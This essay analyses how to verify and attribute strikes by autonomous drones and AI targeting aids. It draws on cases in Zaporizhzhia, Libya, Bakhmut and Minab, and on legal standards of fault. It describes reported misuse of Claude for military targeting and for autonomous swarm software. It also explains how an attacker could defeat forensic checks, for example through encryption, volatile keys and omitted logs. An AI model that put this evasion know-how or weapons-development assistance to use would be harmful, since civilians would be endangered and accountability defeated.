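The same drone can reach a market stall in at least four ways, and a witness in the market would see no difference between them. An operator can steer it by video until it hits. An operator can mark a target on the screen and let software follow it for the last few hundred metres, which helps when jamming cuts the link near the ground. Someone can enter the coordinates before launch. Or the drone can fly to an area, search for objects like those in its training images, and attack one. Only this last method clearly breaks A's rule that a person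 must confirm the particular object.

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, contrasts this problem with nuclear proliferation, where inspectors can look for conspicuous equipment such as a cascade of centrifuges. A software setting has no such outward sign, and it can change in mid-flight. Komersant Ukrainian quotes a description of a Ukrainian drone that switches to autonomous mode only well past the point from which it could return. A recording of that drone's radio traffic might show an operator at work for most of the flight, although the operator had no part in the attack.

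A therefore has to rule out two innocent explanations: that an operator chose the target during the flight, or that someone set it before launch. Almost no single piece of evidence rules out both.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead, or how B can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions | Whether the drone was sending video to an operator | Sensors may miss a frequency; a link may be open with nobody using it |
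| Antennas and receivers | Whether an operator could have reached the drone | A drone with both modes has them anyway; B can fit a dummy |
| Onboard processor | Whether the drone could run recognition software | The same chip can serve navigation or target tracking |
| Stored images | The planned route, and perhaps what the camera saw | The explosion may destroy them; B can encrypt them or save nothing |
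| Code | Which objects the software looks for, and whether it waits for approval | B can encrypt it; it may not reveal which mode was on |
| Flight behaviour | Reactions too fast, or groups too large, for human control | Tracking software reacts just as fast; B can add a delay |
| Intercepts | An order to use the autonomous mode, or operators discussing a target | B can stage conversations; A may lose the source by publishing |
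| Insiders | Orders, settings and everyday practice | They may have their own motives, and may speak only years later |

Radio evidence is the easiest to misread. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones on a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, so the operator can watch the camera's picture until impact without a radio link. An investigator who finds no antenna should therefore look for a cable spool before concluding that no one was steering the drone. Russia has also attacked Kyiv with long-range drones that carry cameras and communicate through a mesh network, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). These drones relay one another's signals, so a transmission from one may carry another's video and does not prove that anyone was steering the drone that sent it.

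Recognition code can also mislead investigators. benborges.xyz (2025), relaying a report in the German newspaper BILD, describes footage from near Pokrovsk in which software draws green boxes around possible targets and highlights one in red after the operator approves an attack. If the approval step runs on the operator's console, an investigator with only the wreckage might find software that recognises vehicles but no evidence that a person had to approve the attack.

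A clue is useful to the extent that it is more common among autonomous attacks than among permitted ones. Suppose 90 percent of B's autonomous drones carry a powerful processor, but so do 60 percent of the drones whose targets a person chooses. If A initially thought an attack was equally likely to be autonomous or permitted, finding the processor would raise its estimate of an autonomous attack only from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose also that half of the autonomous drones have no receiver, compared with 2 percent of the others. Finding no receiver would raise the estimate from 50 to 96 percent. Finding one would lower it only to 34 percent, because half of the autonomous drones have one too. A can't treat the two clues as independent, because a drone without a receiver needs a better processor to do the operator's work.

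### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap type that looks like a large model aeroplane. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian investigators believed the drone that killed the three people had chosen its final target itself.

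Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so investigators could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They could also read code that, by their account, showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

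The findings are more convincing together than separately. A drone that sent no radio signals could still have been receiving commands, but it would have needed an antenna. A drone without an antenna could have been flying to fixed coordinates, but then it would have had no need for a list of objects to attack. Control through a fibre-optic cable is harder to rule out from the published findings, but some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the investigators had nearly whole aircraft in which to look for a spool.

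The findings that Meduza lists include no camera footage from the last seconds of the flight and no record of what the software detected. The code shows what the drone was programmed to look for, but investigators had to use the code and the flight path to infer what it had found. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths therefore resulted from a navigation failure on the way to the target, which makes it harder to judge whether anyone intended them.

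Even if the investigators are right about everything, Russia could argue that a person chose the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, where the software, which had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, was to pick the final target. If the "particular object" in A's rule is the station, a person confirmed it before launch and the software chose only where to hit it, but if the object is the tank, nobody confirmed it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) takes the stricter view that the operators selected a category. The terrain images could help Russia's defence, because they may show that someone planned a route to that station. A can avoid this argument by stating in its rule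 that confirming a site does not confirm everything on it.

### How far to trust the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence came from Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and has a reason to publicise Russian misconduct. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two unexploded drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. This independently confirms the type of computer in those two drones, but not the radio silence or the meaning of the code.

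Still, the Ukrainian account is probably right. Before the fatal strike, Ukraine had already found similar wreckage, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that interceptors had destroyed such drones near Zaporizhzhia in late June. Ukraine also gains little from making autonomous targeting look scandalous, since its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says its own forces are testing it in Crimea. But a government reluctant to blame Russia could truthfully say that it had only one side's reading of the code. Ukraine could answer this by letting a neutral laboratory copy the memory of several modules and analyse it independently.

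Finding the module in a weapon would not convince such a government that the forbidden use took place. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes Jetson Orins in several kinds of strike weapon with machine vision, and Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile. But a missile may use machine vision to navigate or to recognise a building that a planner selected weeks earlier. Nvidia can't say much about how the modules are used either, because it cannot track each device after sale. It told The New York Times this, and added that it does not sell the modules in Russia but that resellers offer them widely.

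### If the module had been encrypted

If the Russian engineers had encrypted the module, investigators would still have had a drone with a camera, a computer and no antenna, in a group that sent no signals. But they could not have shown that the software was looking for propane tanks. Russia could have said that a planner had chosen the point of impact, and that the computer only compared the ground below with stored pictures to navigate when jamming blocked satellite signals. This story would have fitted all the remaining evidence and explained why the drone carried such a capable computer.

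Investigators may sometimes be able to read a drone's software even if it is encrypted. The drone has to decrypt the software before it can fly, so if the key is stored on board, a good laboratory may be able to extract it from an intact module. The crew could instead load the key just before launch and keep it only in temporary memory, so that it is lost when the power fails. This is somewhat less convenient for the attacker but adds very little expense.

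If every drone in the group had exploded properly, there would have been even less evidence. Fragments might have shown the make of the computer, but investigators would have had trouble proving that the drones had carried no antenna, because an explosion can throw such a small part a long way. The radio recordings would then have been the main evidence, and a recording of silence is convincing only if the sensors were covering the right frequencies at the time.

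The publicity may also have made the investigation harder to repeat. Russian engineers now know that Ukraine read their code, and an obvious precaution is to encrypt the next batch. After any successful investigation, A has to choose whether to publish the code. Publishing it can persuade other governments about one strike, but A may then learn less from the next.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that an operator can fly manually or leave to find its own targets. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021) transmitted a report on the fighting in 2020, when General Khalifa Haftar's forces retreated from western Libya. According to the report's best-known sentence, quoted by WRVO (2021), retreating forces "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal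 autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2".

The panel's sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had made every attack, and it does not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Headlines around the world nevertheless announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* cites Kallenborn's view that the report strongly implied that a Kargu-2 had killed someone. The panel had little reason to be more exact because it was monitoring an arms embargo, which a Turkish drone in Libya violated whether a person or software chose its targets.

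Statements by interested parties did not settle the matter. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, advertised the drone's ability to attack autonomously. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used it this way but accepted that Turkish systems were capable of it. In *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, trusts marketing claims about AI about as much as denials by a state with something to hide. Kallenborn wrote in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that the drone was certainly capable of attacking people autonomously, but that nobody knew whether it had done so.

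B's drones resemble the Kargu-2 more than the Molniyas that hit Zaporizhzhia. They have antennas because they can fly either autonomously or under an operator's control, and B will want those antennas to be found because it publicly claims that its operators are careful. To establish which mode a drone used, A would need the setting from that flight, which the drone might have stored in a log, or radio recordings showing that the link went quiet before the attack. Even that silence would be ambiguous if A had been jamming the link. A should therefore keep exact records of its jamming, so that it can tell whether B's operator could have reached the drone at that moment.

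### Ukraine's attack near Bakhmut

In 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what their developer called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without anyone approving their choices. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the operation to New Scientist in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the drones had no video link, so the Ukrainians sent piloted drones afterwards to see what had happened. They concluded that the attack had destroyed a truck and killed "a couple of soldiers".

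An autonomous attack on people therefore stayed out of public view for about two years. Two deaths and a burnt truck would have attracted little notice on a front where piloted drones did the same kind of damage every day. Any Russian soldiers who collected the wreckage would probably have found radios in it, because the drones used a radio link before cutting it.

The disclosure depended on one man, Kokhanovskyy, who had a commercial reason to advertise what autonomous drones can do. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But he was describing something that embarrassed his own government, at an event its embassy hosted, so he is less likely to have made it up. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly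 Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not officially confirmed the account. It also warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

The attacker lacks records too. Ukraine's commanders had to infer from a later flight what their own drones had hit. If B attacked the city in the same way and then offered to cooperate fully with A, B might have nothing useful to hand over.

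### Kallenborn's proposal

Arms control has traditionally focused on what states make and buy. Anyone with basic programming skills can build a simple autonomous weapon, so Kallenborn instead proposes checking during and after combat whether someone has used one, and punishing the user proportionately. He doesn't expect this to prevent all such use, but thinks it might deter the worst cases.

Investigators would start with how the drones behaved on the battlefield. Drones that react much faster than a person could, or that fly in hundreds and adapt together to events, probably do not each have an operator. Armies also lose many drones, and investigators can collect the remains. They would look for flight logs, altitude data, images and video, and trace the components, as the organisation Conflict Armament Research already does. Kallenborn considers a missing receiver strong evidence of autonomy.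 He considers a specialised AI chip inconclusive, but its absence strong evidence that the drone could not choose targets. Investigators would compare all this with intercepted orders, published policy, and the way the army trains and organises its drone units. Kallenborn acknowledges that self-destruct devices and encryption may keep investigators from getting evidence from the remains, and that military drones are harder to analyse than commercial models with familiar parts.

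The Zaporizhzhia strike is the best case for this method. Investigators found that the drone had the chip but no receiver, and the code showed something that neither finding could. The case also counts against Castellanos-Jankiewicz's claim that nobody can verify what such drones targeted once they fly without a link, although investigators still could not see the camera's images. In Libya, the method would have shown what the Kargu-2 could do, which nobody disputed, but without a log it could not have shown which mode an operator had used. The method would probably have missed the Bakhmut attack, because no outsider would have known which two deaths to investigate.

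Some of Kallenborn's indicators worked poorly in all three cases. Group size would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia or near Bakhmut, because six or ten drones can each have a human pilot. Published policy would have been misleading near Bakhmut, since Ukraine officially prohibited what Kokhanovskyy described. Reaction speed is ambiguous whenever an operator marks a target and software does the final steering.

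His point about missing chips may also help A clear B. If A recovers a drone with no processor able to recognise a vehicle, it can rule out an autonomous attack by that drone and avoid punishing B for an operator's mistake. That lowers *f*, the chance that a compliant B suffers anyway, without requiring B to reveal any code. The test is imperfect because small recognition programs can run slowly on ordinary processors, and an unarmed scout might have recognised the target and sent it to the drone. A should therefore check what the processor could do, whatever its maker calls it, and where the drone's instructions came from.

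The method is also better at detecting repeated use than a single violation. Suppose that one drone in ten fails to explode, and that A's partners in the city recover half of those. A then has a 5 percent chance of getting an intact drone from each one B launches. The chance of recovering at least one is about 26 percent after a raid by six drones (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26) and about 95 percent after sixty drones. A might therefore fail to prove anything about the market strike and still show, a month later, that B's units were routinely flying with the autonomous mode switched on. B could reduce A's chances by fitting better fuses or by using the mode only rarely, though rare use would give A part of what it wants.

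The calculation assumes that somebody friendly to A holds the ground where the drones fall. The city's emergency services will reach the market first, and they have a strong motive to blame B. If they move the wreckage before anyone photographs it, B can claim that they removed an antenna or planted a module. A can reduce this risk by training local teams to film the site, record each part and seal the electronics. If B's troops capture the district, they can take the evidence away.

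### Uses that leave no wreckage

None of this helps with a decision-support system. If software puts a building on a target list and an officer approves it after twenty seconds, an ordinary bomb from an ordinary aircraft does the damage. The fragments would be identical if a team of analysts had studied the building for a week, so the evidence of how the target was chosen is in B's own files.

The pace of an air campaign does at least limit how much checking could have taken place. Suppose A learns that B has twenty officers reviewing targets, each for ten hours a day. Together they have 12,000 minutes a day. If B strikes 2,400 new targets in a day, the average review cannot have lasted more than five minutes, and B must have broken any rule that required ten minutes for each target. But A would need to know the number of reviewers, and B could reply that it had examined many of the targets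 months before the war. That reply would fail only for targets that could not have existed earlier, such as vehicles on the move.

Otherwise A depends on people and companies with access to the system. The Israeli officers who described Lavender to journalists gave details of everyday practice that no satellite could have provided, but they spoke after the attacks. Suppliers may notice a forbidden use earlier. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on misuse of its model Claude, which described an Iran-linked operation that had used Claude to help target US naval forces (Basu 2026, *Anthropic report*). Nothing at the site of an attack would have revealed this use.

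The same Anthropic report contained evidence that a Russian group was using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of small attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). A supplier in this position may see the code while its customers are writing it, which is better than trying to recover it from a burnt module after an attack. Anthropic said it had disrupted the misuse it found and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026).

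Supplier evidence has two large gaps. It can show that someone was developing a capability without showing that an army ever used it. It also covers only the work that passes through the supplier's own service. A group that loses its account can download a model with published weights and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can monitor its use. Martin also notes that Anthropic did not give overall figures for the misuse it detects, so outsiders can't judge how much misuse such reports leave out.

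Violations are even harder to identify in nuclear command, because the forbidden arrangement may sit unused for decades and nobody would be able to investigate it after a launch. A foreign intelligence service could listen to exercises and measure the time between a simulated warning and the launch order. If the order goes out within two seconds, no person can have weighed the decision. A delay of six minutes would prove much less, since the software might be designed to wait that long, and officers might follow a different procedure in exercises than in a war.

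The history of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, suggests how such arrangements come to light. Perimeter was in service by the mid-1980s, but the public learned how it worked only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed and people who knew the system talked to the American analyst Bruce Blair.

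## Telling a deliberate violation from an accident

Suppose investigators recover the drone that hit the market, and its memory shows that it picked out the delivery van without an operator. A then knows that the attack was autonomous, but not whether anyone in B wanted an autonomous attack in the city or knew that one was likely. A would have good reason to punish B if its high command had ordered the attack, but much less if a technician had caused it by loading the wrong settings.

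### Seven explanations for one strike

The laws of war protect a market from attack, so B will probably deny that it meant to hit one. At least seven explanations could fit the same damage.

| Explanation | Evidence that would set it apart | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| B's leaders ordered it | An instruction to attack the market; further strikes on similar places | B's command; perhaps A's eavesdroppers |
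| B foresaw the risk and accepted it | Test results or warnings that someone read before approving the mission | B's drone force; the software's developer |
| The software misclassified the van | The stored picture with its wrong label; the same error in later tests | Whoever has the drone; the developer |
| B relied on old data | A dated target file whose coordinates match the point of impact | B's intelligence service; satellite companies, for pictures of what had changed |
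| Jamming or deception misdirected the drone | Records of interference at that time and place | Whoever did the jamming, possibly A |
| A unit acted without authority | Earlier orders forbidding the attack; an arrest afterwards | B's command; the unit |
| A third party staged it | A radar track leading back to a launch site outside B's control | A's radar operators; the third party |

B holds most of the decisive evidence, but A can learn something by waiting to see where further strikes fall. If the software confuses vans with armoured vehicles, B's drones will hit vans wherever they find them, including empty ones on country roads. If B's commanders want to frighten people away from markets, the strikes will cluster around markets at busy hours. A may be unsure after one strike but fairly confident after ten.

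Investigators who have the software can also test it on photographs of the van. If it labels the van an armoured vehicle in 80 out of 100 photographs, an error is a credible explanation. But an ordinary test before the war would have revealed such a large fault, so the result also makes B look careless. If B ran that test and sent the drones anyway, somebody foresaw the risk and accepted it. A would need B's test reports to find out whether this happened.

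Old data can make an accident look deliberate, because the weapon hits exactly the point its planners chose. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with precision-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that July that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement office. The agency had used a flawed method to locate it, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's current address. The United States apologised and later paid compensation, but the Chinese government rejected the explanation, and its officials found it hard to believe that such an advanced military did not know where an embassy was.

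If A was jamming the city, A's own records may contain the best evidence in B's favour. An enemy can also cause an error without intending to, as Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out in *Algorithmic fog of war*, a study of opaque AI and the laws of war. For instance, the city's defenders might hang netting over their armoured vehicles to hide them. If B's software had learned to associate netting with armour, it might attack a market stall whose awning looks like netting.

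B could easily claim that a unit had acted without authority, so A should look at what B does next. B would have to give something up to arrest the commander, disable the autonomous mode across its force and compensate the victims, and a government that had ordered the attack would be less willing to do so. These steps wouldn't prove that the attack was unauthorized, though, because B might punish a lieutenant who had obeyed orders. A third party that wanted A and B to fight could also use a drone captured from B, and then even a perfect analysis of the wreckage would point to B.

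An act can also be both deliberate and mistaken. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East because an analyst had relied on chatbot output that falsely described the ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have been right to call it deliberate, even though it resulted from a software error.

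### What opacity adds

Even a neural network's developers may be unable to explain its output, and Kwik and Van Engers add that a weapon can be opaque as a whole even if engineers understand each of its models. For example, a drone's navigation software affects the angle from which its camera films the van, and that angle may affect how the classifier labels the van.

Some design choices make this worse. If the software keeps learning in the field, the version that engineers examine in March may differ from the one that attacked in January. If its designers added randomness to keep an enemy from predicting the drone's behaviour, two runs on the same picture may give different results.

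The records may also be missing. An attack drone usually destroys itself along with its target, and near Bakhmut even the attackers had to send other drones to see what theirs had hit. But a Just Security analysis of how AI affects war crimes investigations notes that digital systems can improve the evidence by logging decisions automatically. A log of who switched on the autonomous mode, and when, would be more reliable than an officer's memory. It will exist only if B asked its engineers to build one and chose a design that preserves it.

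Intent is hard to locate because many people contribute to an attack. The lawyer Marta Bo, replying to an article by Kevin Jon Heller in the Harvard National Security Journal, writes that control over such weapons is spread among programmers, the workers who label training data, commanders and operators. In B's case, a contractor may have included too few delivery vans in the training pictures. An engineer may have lowered the confidence required for an attack because the army complained about missed tanks. A colonel then sent the unit into the city, and a sergeant switched on the autonomous mode when the radio link failed. Each made the strike on the market more likely without wanting it, and each can blame someone else.

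An American fraud case suggests that intent can be hard to prove when software carries out the act. The trader Michael Coscia used a program to place large orders that he meant to cancel, which misled other traders about demand. According to Kwik and Van Engers, the court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would do this. They cite a commentator who doubts that prosecutors could have won without that testimony. A learning program told only to maximise profit might have learned the same tactic without anyone asking for it. B's commanders might similarly ask for software that destroys as many military vehicles as possible. If the software learned to search markets because vehicles gather there, there would be no order to attack markets for investigators to find.

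### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. President Donald Trump said in March that Iran had done it. But a preliminary American investigation found the United States responsible, and a person familiar with it said that US Central Command had used outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

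Published evidence rules out some of the other explanations. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out a missile aimed at the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound and sent off course by jamming or a fault. The press accounts also do not suggest that a unit acted without authority, since the site was on the first day's target list.

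There is strong evidence that the American data was out of date. The school building had once been part of the Guard compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. Torpey, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the base. A satellite picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

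The reason nobody caught the error is less clear. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, described over-reliance on the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Someone entered the school into the system as a Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

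CNN's sources say officials disregarded warnings, while Bloomberg's say users waited for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in one system and the users were relying on another, or if the accounts concern different people. The difference matters because ignoring a known risk is a more serious fault than trusting software too much.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government kept primary responsibility for data quality. But after the strike Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that software could have helped to catch the error. This does not establish that Maven malfunctioned, and the bombing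 of the embassy in Belgrade shows that a military can make the same kind of mistake without AI.

The pace of the campaign and staff cuts also contributed. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time to check them. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site in Minab.

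The official inquiry has moved slowly. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said that further delay was necessary because the failures went back years. In July, lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, the report had been nearly complete for months, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

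Outsiders therefore cannot tell who approved the target, how long that person spent on it, or whether anyone looked at a recent picture. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but that decision could still have been a formality. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Planners might have chosen the site even without Maven, since the databases had listed it as military for years.

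Minab is one of the most closely studied strikes of the war, and the evidence includes satellite pictures, missile debris and leaks from inside the Pentagon. That evidence was enough to identify the attacker and the likely source of the error, but not to establish what the people who approved the strike knew. A would usually have less evidence than this about B.

### Opacity as an excuse

If A excuses B whenever B cannot explain what its software did, B will have a reason to keep its software hard to explain. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could shield users and designers from blame by keeping them ignorant. B could skip tests in cities so that no report recorded a high error rate, buy a classifier whose supplier refuses to disclose its workings, or leave out the log, supposedly to save weight. Each of these choices could also have an innocent explanation, and A could hardly prove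 B's motive.

Secrecy after the strike brings similar benefits. A government can announce an investigation and then decline to answer questions while it continues. More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March what part AI had played in identifying the school in Minab, and it had given no public answer by September. In a later interview, Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened, although his government held most of the records that could have answered the question.

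Staying silent can also hurt B, because outsiders may assume the worst. But A should be careful about treating B's silence as an admission, since B has military secrets to protect even if it is innocent. Silence is more suspicious if B could answer without revealing anything useful to an enemy. For example, B could say when it last updated a target file without revealing how it chose the target.

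The excuse works only if people accept it, and experiments suggest they often don't. In *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh ran a survey experiment on failed missions and civilian casualties. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon was involved, and also held its designers and programmers partly responsible. Bo, citing research on medical errors, notes that people tolerate mistakes by AI less than mistakes by humans.

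People may judge machines by different considerations than they judge humans, though. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three survey studies about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. The decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system. Of the participants, 72 percent were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51 percent about the autonomous drone. Among those who were, more than 80 percent thought the strike should go ahead, regardless of who or what was deciding. But they assigned blame differently, apparently because they saw the pilot more often than the machines as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

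In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in cases where a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine made an error, participants put more blame on whichever had made it. When both did, they blamed the machine less. This suggests that in the market case the public might focus on the sergeant who switched on the autonomous mode and give too little attention to a defective classifier.

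None of these studies asked officials how they would treat a rival government that blamed its software. Officials would probably be less forgiving than the survey participants, because they already distrust the rival and know it has a reason to lie. China's reaction to the bombing in Belgrade is consistent with that, but it is only one case.

### Four standards of fault

A needs to decide what state of mind or lack of care makes B answerable. Under a standard of intent, A must show that B's people meant to hit the market or knew that they would. Under recklessness, A must show that they knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. Under negligence, A need only show that a careful officer would have recognised the risk. Under strict liability, B is answerable for the result however careful its people were.

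The strike on Minab shows why the choice of threshold matters. No published evidence shows that American officers knew they were attacking a school, so a charge that required intent would probably fail. The International Criminal Court generally requires something close to intent. Kwik and Van Engers explain that a defendant must have known the result would follow in the ordinary course of events, and a commander who doesn't understand his weapon can deny knowing that.

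The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, by recklessly striking the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) also considers that recklessness may make the attack criminal. But proving recklessness requires evidence of what people knew, and the press accounts differ on this. The White House and the State Department both rejected the mission's report.

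Negligence is easier to argue from public evidence than intent is. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites the argument that journalists were able to identify the building as civilian from open sources. It maintains that the duty to verify a target covers the stages that use AI. A legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) finds that the strike may not meet the international standard of wilfulness. The analysis suggests using an article of American military law that would require prosecutors to prove only culpable neglect of a duty.

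Standards of care also depend on what armies usually do. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a failure of fundamental targeting standards, but that reliance on outdated imagery was common. If A judged B only by common practice, an army could lower the standard for everyone by being careless often. A should ask what B could feasibly have checked in the time available, and whether B chose to allow so little time.

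Negligence is probably the highest standard of fault that A could prove without B's files, because old satellite pictures, a website or a map can show what B should have known. Proving intent or recklessness usually requires a leak or an intercepted message. Strict liability requires the least evidence, but A would then treat a careful army and a careless one alike.

An honest mistake of fact complicates all the standards except strict liability. A soldier who fires at a bus in the belief that it is an enemy tank does not commit a war crime. According to Kwik and Van Engers, the laws of war do not penalise people who act reasonably and in good faith but are unlucky or mistaken. The laws do require attackers to consider the available intelligence and the limits of their weapons. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, adds that an attack can violate the laws of war without being a war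 crime.

This rule is hard to apply to a drone that chooses its own target. When B's software labelled the van an armoured vehicle, nobody in B had any belief about the van. The sergeant believed only that the drone would usually choose correctly. Whether the mistake was reasonable therefore depends on what B knew about the drone before it took off.

### When the state is responsible

The difficulty about intent comes mostly from criminal law, which punishes individuals. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, explains that a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Proof of intent or fault is usually unnecessary, though some obligations, such as those on genocide, require intent. A responsible state must stop the violation, repair the damage and, where appropriate,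 guarantee that it will not happen again.

Some of the seven explanations matter less under these rules. If one of B's units attacked the market without authority while acting in its official role, B is still responsible, because a state answers for its armed forces even when they disobey instructions. B would have a better defence if an independent militia flew the drone or a third party staged the attack. Kwik and Van Engers argue that blaming the machine doesn't remove responsibility either, because the law places obligations on people, not on their tools.

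Even without an intent requirement, not every civilian death is a breach. The underlying rules often require care, such as taking all feasible precautions, so B can still argue that it was careful and unlucky. A's warning is A's own rule, and B could break it without violating any law, for example by letting a drone choose a real tank inside the ring road. State responsibility therefore helps A most when an attack violates both the warning and the law, because A can then demand compensation and changes to B's procedures without accusing anyone of murder.

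The defender may also be at fault. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, suggests Iran may have breached its own duty to protect civilians, since the school stood beside a military base. Similarly, the city's defenders might have parked armoured vehicles near the market. That would make B's error easier to understand, but B would still have had to check what it was attacking.

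### Judging the decision to deploy

For a weapon that operates autonomously once activated, Boutin treats the relevant conduct as that of the people who decided to use it and set its limits, rather than looking for a human decision in the last seconds before impact. An operator with a formal power to abort may have too little time and information to use it meaningfully. Boutin thinks this also applies to some systems that only recommend targets, if the operator cannot really assess their recommendations.

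On this approach, A would ask what B had tested, and where. Suppose B's engineers tested the classifier on 2,000 pictures from open country, and it mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1 percent of them. They never tested it in a city, where the rate would have been 15 percent. B therefore had no basis for using it at a market, and A could see this without understanding the neural network. Boutin also argues that a state buying military AI must seek information from the supplier and test the product, and that wilful blindness is no excuse.

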